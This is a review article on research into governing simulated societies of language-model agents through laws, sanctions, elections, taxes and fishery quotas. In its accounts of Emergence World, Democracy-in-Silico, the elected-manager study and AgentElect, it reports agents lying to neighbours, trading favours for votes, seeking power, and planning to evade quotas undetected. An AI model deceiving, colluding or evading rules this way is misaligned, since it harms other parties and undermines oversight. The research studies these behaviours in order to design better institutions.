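# Governance in societies of AI agents: voting, resource rules and their effect on harmful behaviour

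## How rules can act on a society of AI agents

Research on governance in societies of AI agents examines whether laws, votes, taxes and punishments change how the agents behave in a shared environment. Researchers simulate a small world, such as a town, fishery or market, place several language models in it and give them rules. They then count thefts, fights, lies, emptied fisheries or divided markets, and compare worlds with different rules. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026. They centre on the distinction between forbidding an act and making it impossible, which is decades older than language models.

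### Agents, tool calls and societies

In this research, an agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a prompt describing its role, its situation and the rules, and chooses an action. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the loop starts again. The model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format that the software recognises, such as a command to pay a neighbour or cast a vote. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI built a town of ten such agents, with laws but no enforcement. The agents could move, speak and trade only by tool call. The software discarded anything else a model wrote at the end of its turn, so an agent could not steal something just by writing that it had.

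The list of tools therefore determines what can happen in such a world. The town had more than 120 tools, many of which worked only under certain conditions. For example, an agent could vote only while standing in the town hall and could file a complaint only at the police station. The software checked these conditions each time an agent called a tool, regardless of what the agent argued.

An agent society is a group of agents that share an environment, interact over time and live under common rules. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They require that each agent have an objective it can pursue against the others, that a system of rules bind them all, that the agents make their own decisions, and that the population be large and its interactions lasting. This excludes a planner, an executor and a reviewer who write software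 together, because they serve a single goal, and two or three agents haggling over prices, because they are too few. Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system meets all four requirements, which is a reason to be cautious about applying results from ten simulated townspeople to larger populations.

Larger populations exist. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for agents with more than 770,000 registered members, about 12% of whom were active when researchers studied it. Outside researchers cannot rerun Moltbook under different laws, but they can restart a simulated town from the same starting conditions as often as their budget allows.

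### One theft under three kinds of rule

Credits were the currency of Emergence World. Agents needed them to recharge their energy, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. One tool let an agent steal credits from another agent standing close by. The thief took everything the victim had, up to ten credits, and then ran home automatically.

The prompt described theft as "not recommended", illegal and risky, and the tool's description called it a criminal act that the victim and bystanders would notice. This is a stated rule, a prohibition that the agents can read but that nothing enforces. Victims could complain at the police station, but Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), who later rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs, report in *Guardrails Between Agents* that a complaint had no effect. The original designers intended this because they wanted to see what agents do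 when a forbidden act is available.

The rebuilt town, CoordX World, applied two other kinds of rule to the same theft. Its makers work for CoordX and were testing a protocol that two of them had designed. In some runs, a theft could bring a sanction, which is a penalty imposed after a violation. The call still succeeded and the victim still lost the credits, but a victim or witness could report the thief, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. In one version, a correct report had a 21.1% chance of being proven, a figure taken from the share of thefts from a person that lead to legal action in the Australian state of New South Wales. In another, a signed log of every action provided the proof, so every correct report succeeded.

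In other runs, the software blocked theft. An agent could still try to steal, but the call failed, no credits moved and the log recorded a blocked attempt. Blocking works the same way whether an agent respects the law, despises it or has forgotten it.

Its weakness is that someone must list the forbidden acts in advance, in a form that software can recognise. Software can recognise a call to the theft tool by its name, but it can't identify a lie this way because agents use the same messaging tool to lie and to tell the truth. One agent in Emergence World held about 15 credits while telling its neighbours that it was dying and needed one credit. A ban on the theft tool would not have prevented this appeal, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not judge whether a permitted message is misleading.

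Even in the town without enforcement, the software blocked any theft unless the thief stood beside the victim. The designers had decided which limits to build into the software and which to state only in words.

### Social laws and electronic institutions

The idea of setting laws for software agents comes from robotics. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a hypothetical building with a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. One person could not plan every robot's path, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would spend most of their time negotiating. The paper proposes social laws, which are constraints that all the programmers accept beforehand, such as keeping to the right of the path.

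They proved what such laws can achieve for robots on an n-by-n grid. Under the simplest law, every robot moves constantly along one winding loop that passes through all the squares. No two robots collide, and each reaches its target in a number of steps that grows with n², but a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach the square next to it. A second law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, also prevents collisions but lets them take much shorter routes. Both proofs assume that every programmer obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that when different designers build the agents, some may find a law irrational to follow.

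Later researchers stopped assuming that programs would obey the rules. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces how work on social laws led to normative multi-agent systems, in which norms are represented explicitly and programs can reason about them, follow them or break them. Researchers in this field call blocking forbidden actions "regimentation", monitoring combined with sanctions "enforcement", and revising norms that fail "meta-governance".

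Electronic institutions apply these ideas in working software platforms, typically for auctions and trade, whose operators can neither see nor change the inner workings of the agents they admit. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) describe one such platform in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*. It assigns each agent a "governor", an intermediary program that passes on only the messages permitted at that stage of the proceedings. They considered this form of blocking too confining, so they added rules that detect a violation and oblige an enforcing agent to respond. In their example, an agent that smokes loses 50 credits.

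*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, by Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, from the same year, illustrates how much the choice matters with three chess settings where the rules are identical but the players face different games. On an electronic board, a rook cannot move like a bishop. On a physical board with a referee who never errs, a player can make the illegal move, perhaps to distract the opponent, and takes the consequences. With a fallible referee, the move may go unnoticed, so whether the players trust each other starts to matter.

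Grossi and colleagues also showed why sanctions need more rules than blocking does. Sanctions require a rule about who checks for violations and another about how to respond. The checkers can break those rules too, so they also need supervision, and the chain ends only at a level where the software blocks violations or where nobody punishes them. Designers may still prefer sanctions, because blocking can be clumsy. A postal service could eliminate damaged deliveries by making every courier wait while the addressee opens the parcel, but few people would want such a service. Grossi and colleagues wrote that no designer of an electronic institution would accept norms whose violation triggers no reaction, but the law against theft in Emergence World was such a norm.

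### Votes and resource rules

Voting lets the agents change the rules themselves. Its effect depends on who may propose a measure, what share of votes the measure needs, and what happens once it passes. In Emergence World, any agent could submit a proposal at the town hall. A proposal passed if 70% of all agents supported it. The proposer counted as a supporter, so in a town of ten a proposal needed six more votes. A language model outside the population, the Town Hall Administrator, then carried out the decision. The Administrator could amend the constitution (the town's written basic rules), add a tool, change simulation settings, or create and delete agents.

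These outcomes differ in how directly they affect the agents. Deleting an agent changes the world itself, but adding an article to the constitution only changes the text that the agents read. Even if a vote is binding, in that the administrator always carries it out, the resulting law may still have no enforcement mechanism.

Resource rules determine how much each agent gets. A quota limits what an agent may take, a tax removes part of what it holds, and redistribution gives the proceeds to other agents. Each rule can be a request, a duty backed by a fine, or a constraint built into the software. An agent can evade a tax if it has to make the tool call that pays it, but not if the software deducts the tax automatically.

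Much of the thinking about quotas goes back to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water, which everyone may draw on and overuse destroys. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, published in 2010, she recalled giving up her search for the specific rules that distinguish communities that preserve their resource from those that ruin it. Her team had found 112 different rules about harvesting and related choices alone. The lasting arrangements shared more general features. They had clear boundaries, most users could take part in changing the rules, monitors were users themselves or answered to them, and sanctions started very low and rose with repeated violations.

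Ostrom and her colleagues also ran laboratory experiments in which eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool whose return depended on how much everyone put in. The group did far better with a total of 36 tokens in the pool than with the 64 predicted for self-interested players, and players who could not communicate put in more than 64. Letting players talk greatly improved results, even though their promises were not enforceable. Players who could pay to fine one another but could not talk raised gross earnings but spent much of the gain on fines. Groups that could talk and chose to adopt a sanctioning system reached 90% of the best possible return. Because these groups chose sanctions themselves, the figure may partly reflect the kind of group that agrees on them.

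In one field experiment that Ostrom reports, Colombian villagers under a harvest limit imposed from outside, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection, took more from a simulated forest than villagers who had no limit but could talk to one another. GovSim poses the same kind of problem to language models instead of people, using a shared fishery with and without leaders and norms.

### When a sanction deters

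The usual account of why punishment works comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968. It treats an offender as someone who compares gains with costs. Let g be the gain from a violation, p the chance that the offender is caught and punished, and S the loss that the punishment inflicts. The sanction deters a self-interested actor when

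p × S ≥ g.

Suppose a theft brings in 10 credits, the fine is 20, and one theft in five is punished. The expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 credits, which is less than the gain. For the loss to match the gain, the town must raise the fine to 50 or the chance of punishment to one in two. That chance depends partly on how often victims report thefts. If every correct report leads to punishment but victims report only one theft in ten, the fine must be 100. A fine also cannot exceed what the offender owns. Agents in Emergence World began with three credits each, so a court could not have collected a fine of 50 at the start and would have needed another penalty, such as suspension or expulsion.

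Even an agent that knows it will be punished may break a norm if the benefit is larger than the penalty, as Grossi and colleagues observed. The formula also treats certainty and severity as interchangeable, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite research that found the certainty of being caught deters people more than severity does.

A more basic doubt is whether penalties can deter a language model at all. Becker assumes an offender who wants the gain, dislikes the penalty and has some idea of the odds. A language model acts on its training and its prompt, which may give it no reason to avoid a fine. Emergence World assigned one resident, Anchor, the role of a mediator who must "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontation. CoordX World reused the profile, and in its written reasoning there, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict its role called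 for. Hyland-Wood and colleagues infer that a sanction may not change an agent's behaviour if the prompt stays the same. Their evidence comes from one model and largely from one character, so it shows that deterrence can fail for such agents but not how often.

Agents also learn the odds mainly from what they are told. In one version of CoordX World, the prompt assured agents that "a reported crime is always proven". If crime falls under that prompt, the cause may be the certainty of proof or just the statement that proof is certain. A model whose training discourages stealing may leave its neighbours' credits alone even when p is zero. In that case, a low count of thefts in a town with fines is weak evidence that the fines had any effect.

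### What the studies count as harm

Violence and theft are the easiest harms to count, because agents commit each by calling a specific tool. Akkil and colleagues counted successful calls to such tools, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did the same for punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The calls hurt nobody, and a model may treat them as moves in a game. If a rule blocks every such call, the count is zero whatever the agents try, so only the blocked attempts show what they were inclined to do. A partial block can also shift agents from one harm to another. In one CoordX run, agents used up a limited allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching.

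Agents have no specific tool for deception, so someone has to judge which actions are deceptive. Akkil and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 actions in their logs, then compared the suspected lies with the records of payments and votes. Some of the flags were wrong. For example, the classifier had marked a true complaint about theft and arson as fabricated. Repetition also inflated the totals, because a false claim made to five neighbours counted five times. The 29 flags in the town of Claude models came from about six episodes. The classifier probably missed lies by omission, because it saw only short extracts in batches of fifty.

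Researchers can measure depletion by how much of the resource is left, such as the fish in a fishery. This measure is reliable because it does not depend on the agents' motives, but it is little help in telling whether a collapse came from greed or miscalculation.

Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of others or against their rules, and researchers often have to infer it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied simulated firms that choose how much of several products to sell. They measured how much each firm specialised and how concentrated sales of each product became, and sorted the results into tiers of severity. On this measure, two firms that end up dividing the market count as colluding even if neither proposed it.

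## Project Sid and Democracy-in-Silico: taxes, constitutions and elections

Altera, a company whose stated mission in *What is Project Sid?* is building "digital humans", made an early attempt to give language-model agents political institutions. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company put groups of agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with them. The largest groups had more than 1,000 agents, which overloaded the game server and left some agents unresponsive at times. The taxation experiment was much smaller, with 29 agents and 20 minutes per run. It used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024 that newer ones have long since overtaken, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The experiment's design still matters because agents' behaviour is similarly hard to interpret in later studies.

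### A tax that agents could amend

Of the 29 agents, 25 were constituents, who had occupations such as builder or guard, paid the tax and voted. Three were influencers, whom the researchers prompted to argue either for or against taxation. The last agent, an election manager, stayed in a remote place and handled the amendments.

The constitution set a tax of 20% of each constituent's inventory. Every two minutes a signal announced a tax season, and constituents had 20 seconds to put their payment into a community chest.

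The first five tax seasons took place under the original constitution while the amendment process ran. Five minutes into the run, constituents and influencers gave their opinions of the constitution. A minute later the election manager turned these opinions into amendments, and a minute after that the constituents voted yes, no or abstain on each one. A language model then worked out which amendments had passed and rewrote the constitution. Every agent received the new text ten minutes into the run, and five more tax seasons followed.

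Before the amendment, constituents deposited about 20% of their inventory on average, whether the influencers favoured or opposed the tax. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the amended constitution lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, and the average payment fell from 20% to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose after the amendment, though Ahn and colleagues show the size of the increase only in a graph.

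Ahn and colleagues also ran two control conditions. In the first, they froze the constitution, so influencers still lobbied and constituents still gave feedback, but the text never changed. Payments stayed constant, which suggests that the new text, not the lobbying alone, had changed what agents paid. In the second, they removed the parts of the agents' software that handled social awareness, goals and checks on whether an action had worked. Payments rose after the amendment even when the influencers had campaigned for lower taxes. They conclude that the influencers' effect depended on the removed parts. The result does not explain the rise, or show which part mattered, since several were removed at once. Each condition had four runs with each type of influencer.

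### Respect for law or obedience to the prompt

Nothing forced constituents to pay their taxes, and Ahn and colleagues describe no penalty for missing a payment. They left out police because agents that enforce the law would have made the simulation more complex. They interpret the payments as obedience to law, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-4o followed an instruction. The agents received the constitution as text and a signal reminding them when to pay, and models of this kind are trained to do what their prompts ask.

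The frozen constitution cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that payments will follow the text. The influencers don't help either, because their prompts told them to win support for a different tax rate, and no agent was told to persuade constituents to evade the tax already in force. Evasion would also have gained the agents little. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lacked robust drives such as survival, and without such drives an agent has little need for the stone it would keep.

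The prompts probably shaped the amendment too. One anti-tax influencer's prompt described 20% as "incredibly high" and gave 5–10% as the right rate, the range the amended constitution adopted. The influencers' opinions went to the election manager along with everyone else's. The new rate may therefore have come from the researchers' prompt, with the constituents only approving it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the influence of prompts and surrounding software as an open question for all simulations of this type. It also warns that behaviour that appears to arise among the agents may only repeat patterns from the human writing in their training data.

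A better test would keep the law the same and vary whether the prompt phrases it as a command. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, did this with single agents instead of a society. They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the models were told that a regulation "requires" certified suppliers, with no mention of a fine, ten always complied and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of trials. When they were told only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash.

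Some models therefore treated the regulation as binding however the prompt worded it, while others mostly responded to the command. The neutral wording was also vaguer about what the regulation required, which may account for part of the drop. A weak sanction made some models less compliant than no sanction. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the commanding version also mentioned an unlikely fine of $2,400, the difference in cost between the certified supplier and the cheapest one. GPT-4o was not among the twelve models, so these results do not show whether the taxpayers in Altera's village treated the tax rule as binding or mostly responded to a command.

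### Legislators with hidden motives

The constituents in Minecraft had little reason to abuse their institutions, but in *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) wrote such reasons into the prompts. Their society had 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. Most ran on DeepSeek-R1, and the mediator ran on GPT-4o. Each agent had a detailed profile with past traumas, a hidden agenda and topics that would make it lose its composure. According to his profile, the legislator Chen Chen believed that power is "the only currency that matters" and would call for "temporary" authoritarian measures under pressure.

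The agents debated and legislated over ten sessions. In the fourth, they faced a 40% budget shortfall, and in the ninth, a water shortage and rumours that a council member was diverting supplies to allies.

Srinivasan and Patapati varied three features of the institutions:

- **Elections** used either first-past-the-post, which tends to produce single-party governments, or proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote.
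- **The charter** was either a minimal one, with majority voting and weakly enforced civil rights, or a longer one. The longer charter told legislators and the prime minister to protect minority participation, avoid manipulating procedure in favour of incumbents and put public welfare above their faction's survival.
- **Debate** was either free or led by the mediator, which collected the legislators' positions and drafted a compromise.

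Democracy-in-Silico calls the longer text a "Constitutional AI" charter, after a method of training models, but it only inserts the text into prompts and does not train any models.

Democracy-in-Silico measures self-serving use of power with a Power-Preservation Index. A program searched speeches, bills and media reports for language in eight categories, such as changing rules to block the opposition, bypassing the legislature or suspending civil liberties in an emergency. It rated the severity of each match as low, medium or high and combined the ratings into a score. A higher score means more self-serving language. The paper reports results for three combinations, all with first-past-the-post elections.

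| Average result | Minimal charter, free debate | Longer charter, free debate | Longer charter, mediated debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Change in citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The longer charter halved the index, and adding the mediator halved it again, a total fall of about three quarters. The paper gives no results for proportional representation, so it provides no evidence on which electoral system works better. The comparison also omits the mediator's results under the minimal charter, so the mediator's effect without the longer charter is unknown.

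The index measures what agents say, and the longer charter included an instruction to speak and act for the public good. A lower score could therefore mean that the legislators sought less power or just that they chose more acceptable words. The number of policies is also hard to interpret, because some of the gridlock under the minimal charter was built into the software, which sometimes made a bill fail despite majority support to imitate obstruction in a real parliament.

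The paper's records are also inconsistent. The table reports averages and standard deviations over several runs, but the published configuration lists only one run per combination. The main example of successful mediation under the longer charter comes from a run labelled as using the minimal charter, so either the label is wrong or the mediator cited a charter that was not in force. The halving of the index is best treated as a tentative result that needs retesting.

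*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) later tested whether institutional structure restrains abuse. Its agents played bodies such as a treasury or a parliament under three arrangements, labelled communist, socialist and federal, that differed in how they concentrated and supervised authority. Another language model checked the transcripts for rule-breaking and abuse. The share of runs with at least one such failure ranged from 10% (socialist) to 80% (federal) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 30% (socialist) to 87.5% (communist) for GPT-5 mini. The labels refer to stylised simulations, so these figures are not evidence about real governments.

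Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, produced severe corruption in every run under all three arrangements. S P and Kumaraguru suggest that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm institutional limits, but their results fit this poorly. The larger Qwen3.5-9B produced severe corruption in only half its runs under the socialist arrangement, and the far more capable Claude and GPT models failed less often than either Qwen model.

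### Votes with and without consequences

In one debate, Chen Chen threatened to expose colleagues with secret recordings, but the recordings existed only in the dialogue. The political institutions in Democracy-in-Silico were similarly limited. Rehm (2026) notes in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* that no software turned its election results into changes in what agents could do or own. In Rehm's own simulation, agents pass laws that run as code.

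Srinivasan and Patapati therefore could not test whether a legislator would divert the water or ban a rival party if a tool call allowed it. They also could not test whether agents would keep to a compromise that left them worse off, or whether a charter in the prompt would restrain an official who gained from breaking it. Okamoto and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a charter would, since their purchasing agents became much less compliant when a manager asked them to save money.

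*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) examines how models choose between proposals when the winning rules are never applied. Small open models proposed rules for legal dilemmas about AI and voted for one proposal per round. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points, and an undecided vote earned every agent 5. In groups of ten different models, agents voted for their own proposals between 3% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. In groups of five copies of the same model, the rate reached 87% for Llama 2. Hota and Jokinen attribute the contrast to the diversity of models, but the mixed groups were also twice as large, and agents voting at random would pick themselves 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five. The mixed groups still failed to pick a winner in 30 of 120 rounds.

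Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave an elected manager the power to punish and reward agents. In each round, five agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent earned most by contributing nothing while the others gave everything. The group elected a manager every five rounds. The manager could see each contribution and could spend one token to take three from an agent or give an agent three.

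When the job carried no salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered other agents private deals to win or keep it, typically a favour in return for a vote. With a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 began to offer deals too. Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 offers per 100 turns, and Claude's from 20 to 23.8. Only GPT-4o made no offers in either case. The two sides fulfilled only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end.

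Elections rarely replaced a manager. In 27 elections, single-model groups never replaced the first manager they elected. Mixed groups changed managers in 4 of 48 elections, and each time the post passed between Claude and Grok. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the low turnover to challengers splitting the opposition vote, which let the incumbent win with the largest share. But voters may have had little reason to want a new manager, because in groups of five different models with an elected manager, agents contributed something to the pool in at least 99% of their turns.

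## GovSim: a shared fishery with and without leaders and norms

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether agents could keep a shared stock of fish alive through conversation alone, without elections, quotas or fines. Other researchers have since added elected leaders, voted norms with punishment, and a ruler with special rights to this simulation.

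### How the lake empties

Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the software carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake contains, the software hands out the fish ton by ton at random. A "mayor" then announces each agent's catch, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and the run ends. Otherwise the run ends after twelve months.

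Piatti and colleagues told each agent in its prompt that a ton of fish earns $1,000 and that its goal is to optimise its income "in the long run over many months". They avoided wording that might push the agents towards generosity or greed.

Because the remaining fish double, the agents can take half the stock each month without shrinking it. If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x tons in total, next month's stock is

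min(100, 2 × (h − x)),

which is at least h as long as x is no more than h/2. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons, or 10 per agent. The table follows the stock at the start of each month when all five agents keep asking for the same amount.

| Catch per agent | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Total per agent in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
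| 11 tons | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 39 |
| 15 tons | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

If each agent catches 15 tons, 25 tons remain after the first catch and grow to 50. The agents then try to catch 75 tons and empty the lake. If each agent instead exceeds the sustainable catch by one ton, the lake empties only two months later.

A single agent can still gain by breaking the limit if the others make up for it. Suppose one agent takes 15 tons while the others take 10. The stock falls to 90, and all five must cut their catch to 8 tons for a month to refill the lake. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 23 tons and the others catch 18 each, compared with 20 each if everyone had kept to the limit.

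### The results from 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, in three scenarios with the same arithmetic: a fishery, a pasture where shepherds grazed sheep, and a river that factory owners polluted. The agents failed to sustain the resource in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario. The exceptions were GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in the fishery, where all five runs lasted the full year. A few of the 43 failures were partial. Claude 3 Opus, for example, sustained the pasture in four runs out of five. Most models used up the resource in the first month.

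Agents could sustain the fishery without managing it well. GPT-4o's agents kept the fish stock from collapsing for twelve months but caught only 59% of what the lake could have yielded, while GPT-4-turbo's caught 91%.

These models are now old, and the closest recent comparison comes from Rehm, who ran eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a lake of the same size before letting agents write laws. Without laws, 72.5% of 40 runs lasted all twelve rounds with at least one agent still fishing. In the 2024 fishery, only about one run in five lasted the year. Rehm's version was harsher, because each agent needed seven tons a round to live and dropped out once its savings could not cover a shortfall. The fishery lasted without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs. Several of the eight models were small, cheap versions, so these figures probably understate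 how well the strongest current models would do.

### Miscalculation or unwillingness

A fishery can collapse because agents fail to predict the effects of their catches, or because they foresee those effects and still don't want to fish less. Piatti and colleagues favour the first explanation, and three of their results support it.

GPT-4-turbo's agents sustained the fishery for twelve months but the pasture for only two, although the arithmetic was the same in both scenarios. If greed had caused the pasture's collapse, the fishery should have collapsed too. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture was harder because agents had to keep track of both sheep and grass, whereas the fishery had only fish.

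The researchers also gave each model separate reasoning problems with no group interaction. Accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch accounted for 92% of the variation between models in how long the resource lasted. No model chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time. The correlation does not prove that better reasoning made the resource last longer, because models that reason better also differ in other aspects of their training.

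The strongest support comes from adding one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues call this universalisation, after the moral test "What if everybody does that?" On average, the resource lasted four months longer and each agent harvested 29 more units. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B went from emptying the lake in the first month to sustaining it all year in every run. In the pasture scenario, however, Llama-3-70B still ruined the shared pasture in the first month.

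The sentence raised the moral question but also stated the sustainable amount, so the agents did not have to calculate it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the question alone would have helped. Some agents may also have taken the figure as an instruction, much as the taxpayers in Altera's village may have done with the tax rate. But the figure would have been little use to agents that simply wanted all the fish.

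Conversation can help with both problems, since agents can correct one another's sums and promise restraint. When Piatti and colleagues removed the chat from four of the better-performing models, overuse rose by 22%. In the chats they analysed, 54% of messages were negotiation and 45% shared information or proposed solutions. The remaining 1% excused or punished anyone's behaviour, so agents seldom confronted those who broke agreed limits.

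To test the effect of an uncooperative agent, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a fishery of GPT-4-turbo agents after three months. They prompted it to want only money and not to care whether the lake had fish in the future. The newcomer started with a large catch, then reduced it after the others talked to it, and the fishery lasted the year in all five runs. The average catch per agent fell from 109 to 81 tons, and the shares became less equal. In the pasture, where even groups without a newcomer usually failed, every run with one collapsed, after 4.4 months on average. Talk therefore restrained an openly selfish agent in a stable group, but there is no sign that it could save a group that was already likely to fail.

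Later work gives more weight to willingness. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the fishery's rules but added prompts describing how much the agents liked each other, how far they trusted each other's statements, or how open they were to each other's proposals. They made twelve comparisons between wholly friendly and wholly hostile groups of three agents, across four models including GPT-4.1. The friendly groups managed the lake clearly better in ten of them.

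The arithmetic was the same, so miscalculation alone cannot explain the gap. Hostility may have made the agents less willing to restrain their fishing, or disrupted the conversations in which they worked out a limit. Friendly descriptions had a less consistent advantage over no description. In groups of five, they made little difference for GPT-4.1, often helped Llama-3.3-70B, and sometimes worsened results for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B.

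The two explanations call for different institutions. Agents that cannot work out how much they can sustainably catch need someone to announce a limit, while agents that know the limit and ignore it need a reason to obey it or software that stops them from exceeding it.

### Elected leaders who cannot bind anyone

AgentElect adds leaders who can recommend a catch but cannot impose it. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), most fisheries had eight agents and ran for up to six monthly cycles. The fish stock was also harder to predict, because the fish remaining each month were multiplied by a random factor between one and three.

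In the groups with elections, four agents were candidates and four were voters. The prompts gave the candidates different attitudes towards their own income and that of others:

- An **altruistic** candidate would sacrifice its own income to help the group.
- A **prosocial** candidate wanted everyone to do well, itself included.
- An **individualistic** candidate cared only about its own income.
- A **competitive** candidate wanted to earn more than the others and to reduce what they earned.

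Some groups had one candidate of each type, and others had two of one type and none of another. Voters had no assigned attitude.

Each cycle, the candidates published agendas with catch quotas and plans for enforcement. The candidate with the most votes became leader, and its agenda was added to the agents' prompts when they chose their catches. After the harvest, the leader saw the true figures before anyone else and wrote a report, which could be false. Agendas often promised penalties for overfishing, but the software could not impose them, and every agent still chose its own catch.

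The table gives the average number of cycles survived and the group's total catch when the prompts told agents to be honest. It compares elections to having no leader and to having either of two kinds of permanent leader.

| Model | No leader | Elected leader | Permanent prosocial leader | Permanent competitive leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 cycles, 118 tons | 4.5 cycles, 179 tons | 5.8 cycles, 221 tons | 1.1 cycles, 101 tons |
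| GPT-4.1 | 3.5 cycles, 153 tons | 5.4 cycles, 178 tons | 6.0 cycles, 173 tons | 1.0 cycle, 100 tons |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 cycles, 114 tons | 5.7 cycles, 213 tons | 6.0 cycles, 224 tons | 1.0 cycle, 100 tons |

Faulkner and colleagues report that, across all their settings, groups with elections survived 128.6% longer than leaderless groups and caught 55.4% more fish. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, elections mainly helped by raising the catch. Its leaderless groups almost always kept the fish population from collapsing but fished far too little, and groups with elections caught nearly twice as much.

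The comparison overstates the effect of elections because the groups with elections also contained four agents with assigned attitudes, while the leaderless groups had none. Altruistic candidates took small catches whether or not they won, leaving more fish for everyone else. With GPT-4o, these candidates averaged 4.7 tons a cycle in groups with one candidate of each type, compared with a sustainable share of about 6.25 tons when the lake was full.

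Faulkner and colleagues also found that elected leaders did better on average than permanent ones, but the permanent leaders included competitive ones, who almost always emptied the lake in the first cycle. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader survived longer than groups with elections in all eight combinations of model, group size and honesty prompt, and caught more fish in seven. Having a prosocial leader therefore helped more than holding elections, which helped by giving groups a way to avoid a competitive one.

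Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive candidates often received none. The choice was fairly easy, because selfish candidates tended to state their aims openly. One individualistic candidate's agenda listed "Maximize Personal Gain" as its first principle. Another, whose prompt allowed it to deceive, published its plan to look for ways around the quotas without being caught.

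An agenda that states a quota mainly helps when agents miscalculate. The clearest case is groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents, in which each agent could sustainably take only about 2.5 tons. Without a leader, these groups emptied the lake in the first cycle every time. With elections and honest prompts, they lasted 5.6 cycles on average, although the change in population also affects this comparison.

Elections helped much less when agents were unwilling to limit their catch. A selfish candidate that lost could still fish as it liked, and in mixed GPT-4o groups the competitive candidates took 11.5 tons a cycle, nearly twice a sustainable share. When the prompts permitted deception, eight-agent GPT-4.1 groups lasted 3.3 cycles with elections and 3.4 without leaders.

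### Voted norms with monitoring and punishment

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let agents vote on a norm and punish one another for breaking it. They were concerned that a model might repeat a solution from its training data because GovSim tells agents exactly how their catches affect their income. Their agents are not told this and have to infer it from their own results and those of a few other agents.

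Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and its catch depends on that effort and on how many fish are left. The agent uses a fixed amount each round to live, and starves if its savings run out. The fish grow fastest when the lake is half full, so leaving it full is wasteful.

Every round, each agent proposes a norm in a short text. The agents vote, and the software sends the winning text to all of them. Each agent also sees what a few randomly chosen neighbours have done and may punish one of them. Punishment takes income from both the offender and the punisher. The software doesn't compare catches with the norm, so the agents decide what counts as a violation. The arrangement follows Ostrom's finding that lasting communities let users shape the rules and monitor one another.

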